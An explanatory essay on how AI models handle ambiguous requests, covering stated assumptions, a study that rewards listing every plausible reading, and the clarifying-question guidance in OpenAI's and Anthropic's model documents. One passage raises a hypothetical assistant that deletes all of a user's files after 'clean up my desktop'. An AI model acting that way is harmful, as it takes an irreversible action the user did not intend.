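
### Answering with a stated assumption

A model can answer at once and still tell the user what it has assumed. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, "six minutes" is right only if they want a soft yolk. Adding the four words "for a soft yolk" lets a user who wants a hard yolk notice the mismatch before cooking the egg. In a long answer, the assumption belongs at the start, so that a user who wanted a travel plan for Portland, Maine, can stop reading at "Here is a week in Portland, Oregon".

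Stating an assumption helps only if the user can tell whether it is true. "Assuming your heart tracing is normal" is of little use to a patient who can't read the tracing. A long list of assumptions can also be as tiresome as a long list of questions, so it makes sense to state only those that would change the answer.

To state an assumption, the model also has to detect that it is making one. If training has made it nearly certain that "Portland" means the city in Oregon, it may not generate Maine as an alternative. The model is therefore least likely to state its assumptions when it is overconfident about what the user meant, which is when users need them most.

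### Answering every reading

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list the plausible readings of a request and answer each one. In one example, a user asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia, a region in central Europe, and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The reply lists three readings: the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the state after it (the early Polish state) and the ruler in the 14th century (the Holy Roman Empire).

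Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning with one reward for ambiguous requests and another for clear ones. Let *A* be the set of valid answers, *P* the set of answers the model gives, and *S* the total score after pairing each valid answer with at most one of the model's answers. An exact match adds 1 to *S*. The rewards are:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{S}{|P|}$$

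If an ambiguous request has two valid answers, a model scores 0.5 for giving one of them and 1 for giving both. On a clear request, it scores 1 for the right answer alone and 0.5 if it adds an unnecessary alternative. Training requires the valid answers but no examples of clarifying questions or written interpretations.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, separately on answering questions about a passage during a conversation and on turning requests into database queries. In the table, "full coverage" is the share of ambiguous requests for which the model gave every valid answer. "Precision" is the share of its answers to clear requests that were right.

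| Method | Conversation, full coverage (%) | Conversation, precision (%) | Database, full coverage (%) | Database, precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, 4B model | 45.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Instructions only, 235B model | 45.5 | 42.1 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| SFT, 4B model | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| Two-part reward, 4B model | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

The two-part reward gave the best coverage on both tasks, even against a model with more than 50 times as many parameters. It also worked better on a database test not used for training, where full coverage was 49.1%, against 9.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% for the larger model with instructions only.

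But in conversations, the trained model often listed alternatives even when the question was clear. Its answers included the right one for 90.9% of the clear questions, but only 40.7% of all the answers it gave to those questions were right. So it must have averaged at least 2.2 answers per clear question, when one would have been enough.

The reward may be part of the reason, because it doesn't penalize a wrong extra answer to an ambiguous request, and Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous examples for every clear one. This can't be the whole explanation, because precision on clear database requests was much higher. The reward was also more exact for database queries, since software could check whether two queries returned the same results. For conversations, it depended on how many words two answers shared.

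Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with ACT, an earlier method for training models to ask clarifying questions. Their model scored 83.0 on a measure of similarity to the correct answers, and ACT scored 75.1. They take this as a sign that listing possible interpretations can work better than asking. The comparison only weakly supports that claim, because ACT used a different, older model and the measure doesn't account for the effort of reading a list or answering a question.

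In a human evaluation, three people judged whether the interpretation matched the answer in each of 172 pairs from 60 ambiguous requests. About 90% of their judgments were positive on each task. This is useful because a clearly labeled answer is easy to reject when the label doesn't fit. But the judges accepted a match even when the answer was wrong, and the evaluation did not test whether users like such lists or find the right answer faster.

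### When a list becomes too long

The Silesia list has three short lines, and most people could read it faster than they could answer a question and wait for a reply. Five 400-word travel plans would total 2,000 words, of which the user wants 400. Labels make it easier to skip the other plans, but the user still has to scroll past them. The model would do better to ask for the destination, or to write one plan and mention the alternatives in a sentence.

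Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five interpretations and suggest that clarifying questions may work better when there are more. The length of each answer matters at least as much as the number of answers, since five dates fit on one line but even two complete computer programs may be too much.

Listing alternatives is also wasteful when the request is clear. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving extra plausible readings is better than silently committing to a wrong one. That is reasonable for a question about medication, but in everyday chat the extra answers would add up. If 77 of 100 requests were clear and a chatbot gave an average of 2.2 answers to each, users would get more than 90 answers they didn't need.

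### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The first version, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The newer wording gives models more room to answer with a stated assumption.

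In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) treats misunderstanding as a safety risk. If a user says "clean up my desktop", an assistant might delete all the files. OpenAI wants the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate.

The table compares the two companies' guidance. Dates in brackets refer to versions of the Model Spec.

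| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Ask where appropriate, especially when an action depends on the user's intent (October 2025) | Ask in cases of genuine ambiguity, but not more than necessary on simple agentic tasks |
| Assumptions | State them (February 2025) | Look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much |
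| Length | Be thorough but efficient, and respect length limits (May 2024) | Leave out unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats |
| Uncertainty | Express it (May 2024 and February 2025) | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |

The two companies largely agree, and both leave the difficult part, deciding when to ask, to the model's judgment. "When appropriate" and "genuine ambiguity" don't specify how likely a second reading must be before the model should ask. Their preference for judgment over a fixed rule is understandable, because the right threshold for an email is different from the one for deleting files.

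Users can also change some of these defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model should generally put a user's request ahead of lower-authority policies. For example, a request for a roast would usually override the policy against abuse. By the same logic, a user who writes "don't ask, just draft it" should presumably get a draft.

Sometimes the person who could clear up an ambiguity isn't in the conversation. Askell and colleagues give the example of a business that tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a customer who then writes in French. The business may have wanted English in every case, or may have cared only about formality and not thought about other languages. Claude can't ask the business, so Askell and colleagues suggest that it might reply formally in both languages. This doubles the length of the answer, but that matters little when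 the reply is short.

This guidance describes how models should behave, and their actual behavior can differ. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI researcher Jason Wolfe said the spec "often leads where our models actually are".

The measurements so far don't show how closely models follow the guidance. GPT-4.1 came out after the February 2025 version of the Model Spec and hardly ever asked for clarification in Su and Cardie's test, but OpenAI might not consider a clarifying question appropriate for short trivia, where a guess does little harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in some of its simulated office sessions, but Anthropic released it before publishing the 2026 constitution, so that result can't show whether the new text has made a difference.

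### When a question is worth the delay

Irreversible actions are the clearest case for asking. Suppose the user still needs 20 seconds to answer a question, but a wrong guess deletes files that take two hours to replace. By the earlier formula, the model should ask unless the chance of a mistake is below 20/7,200, or about 0.3%.

Few models are calibrated well enough for a threshold that high to be useful. A simple rule, such as always confirming before deleting anything, is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. An agent can also reduce the need to ask by moving the files to a new folder instead of deleting them, since the user can then undo the change in seconds.

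Asking is also more valuable when the possible readings lead to very different answers. In another of Saparina and Lapata's examples, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. An agent with access to the database can run both queries and compare the results. If every horror film had a budget of 20 million, the results would be identical and there would be no point in asking the user to clarify. If one query returned five films and the other 500, the agent could show the shorter list and explain what it left out, or ask which reading the user meant.

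A model can't work out or look up a fact that only the user has, such as the dog's weight in the prednisone example. It may still be able to give part of the answer. If the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, it can tell the owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5, and offer to do the calculation. That is safer than making up a weight and quicker than asking for it first. But when a user asks what size of replacement window to buy, every useful recommendation depends on the measurements. The model should ask for them and, if the user may not know how to measure a window, explain how in the same message.
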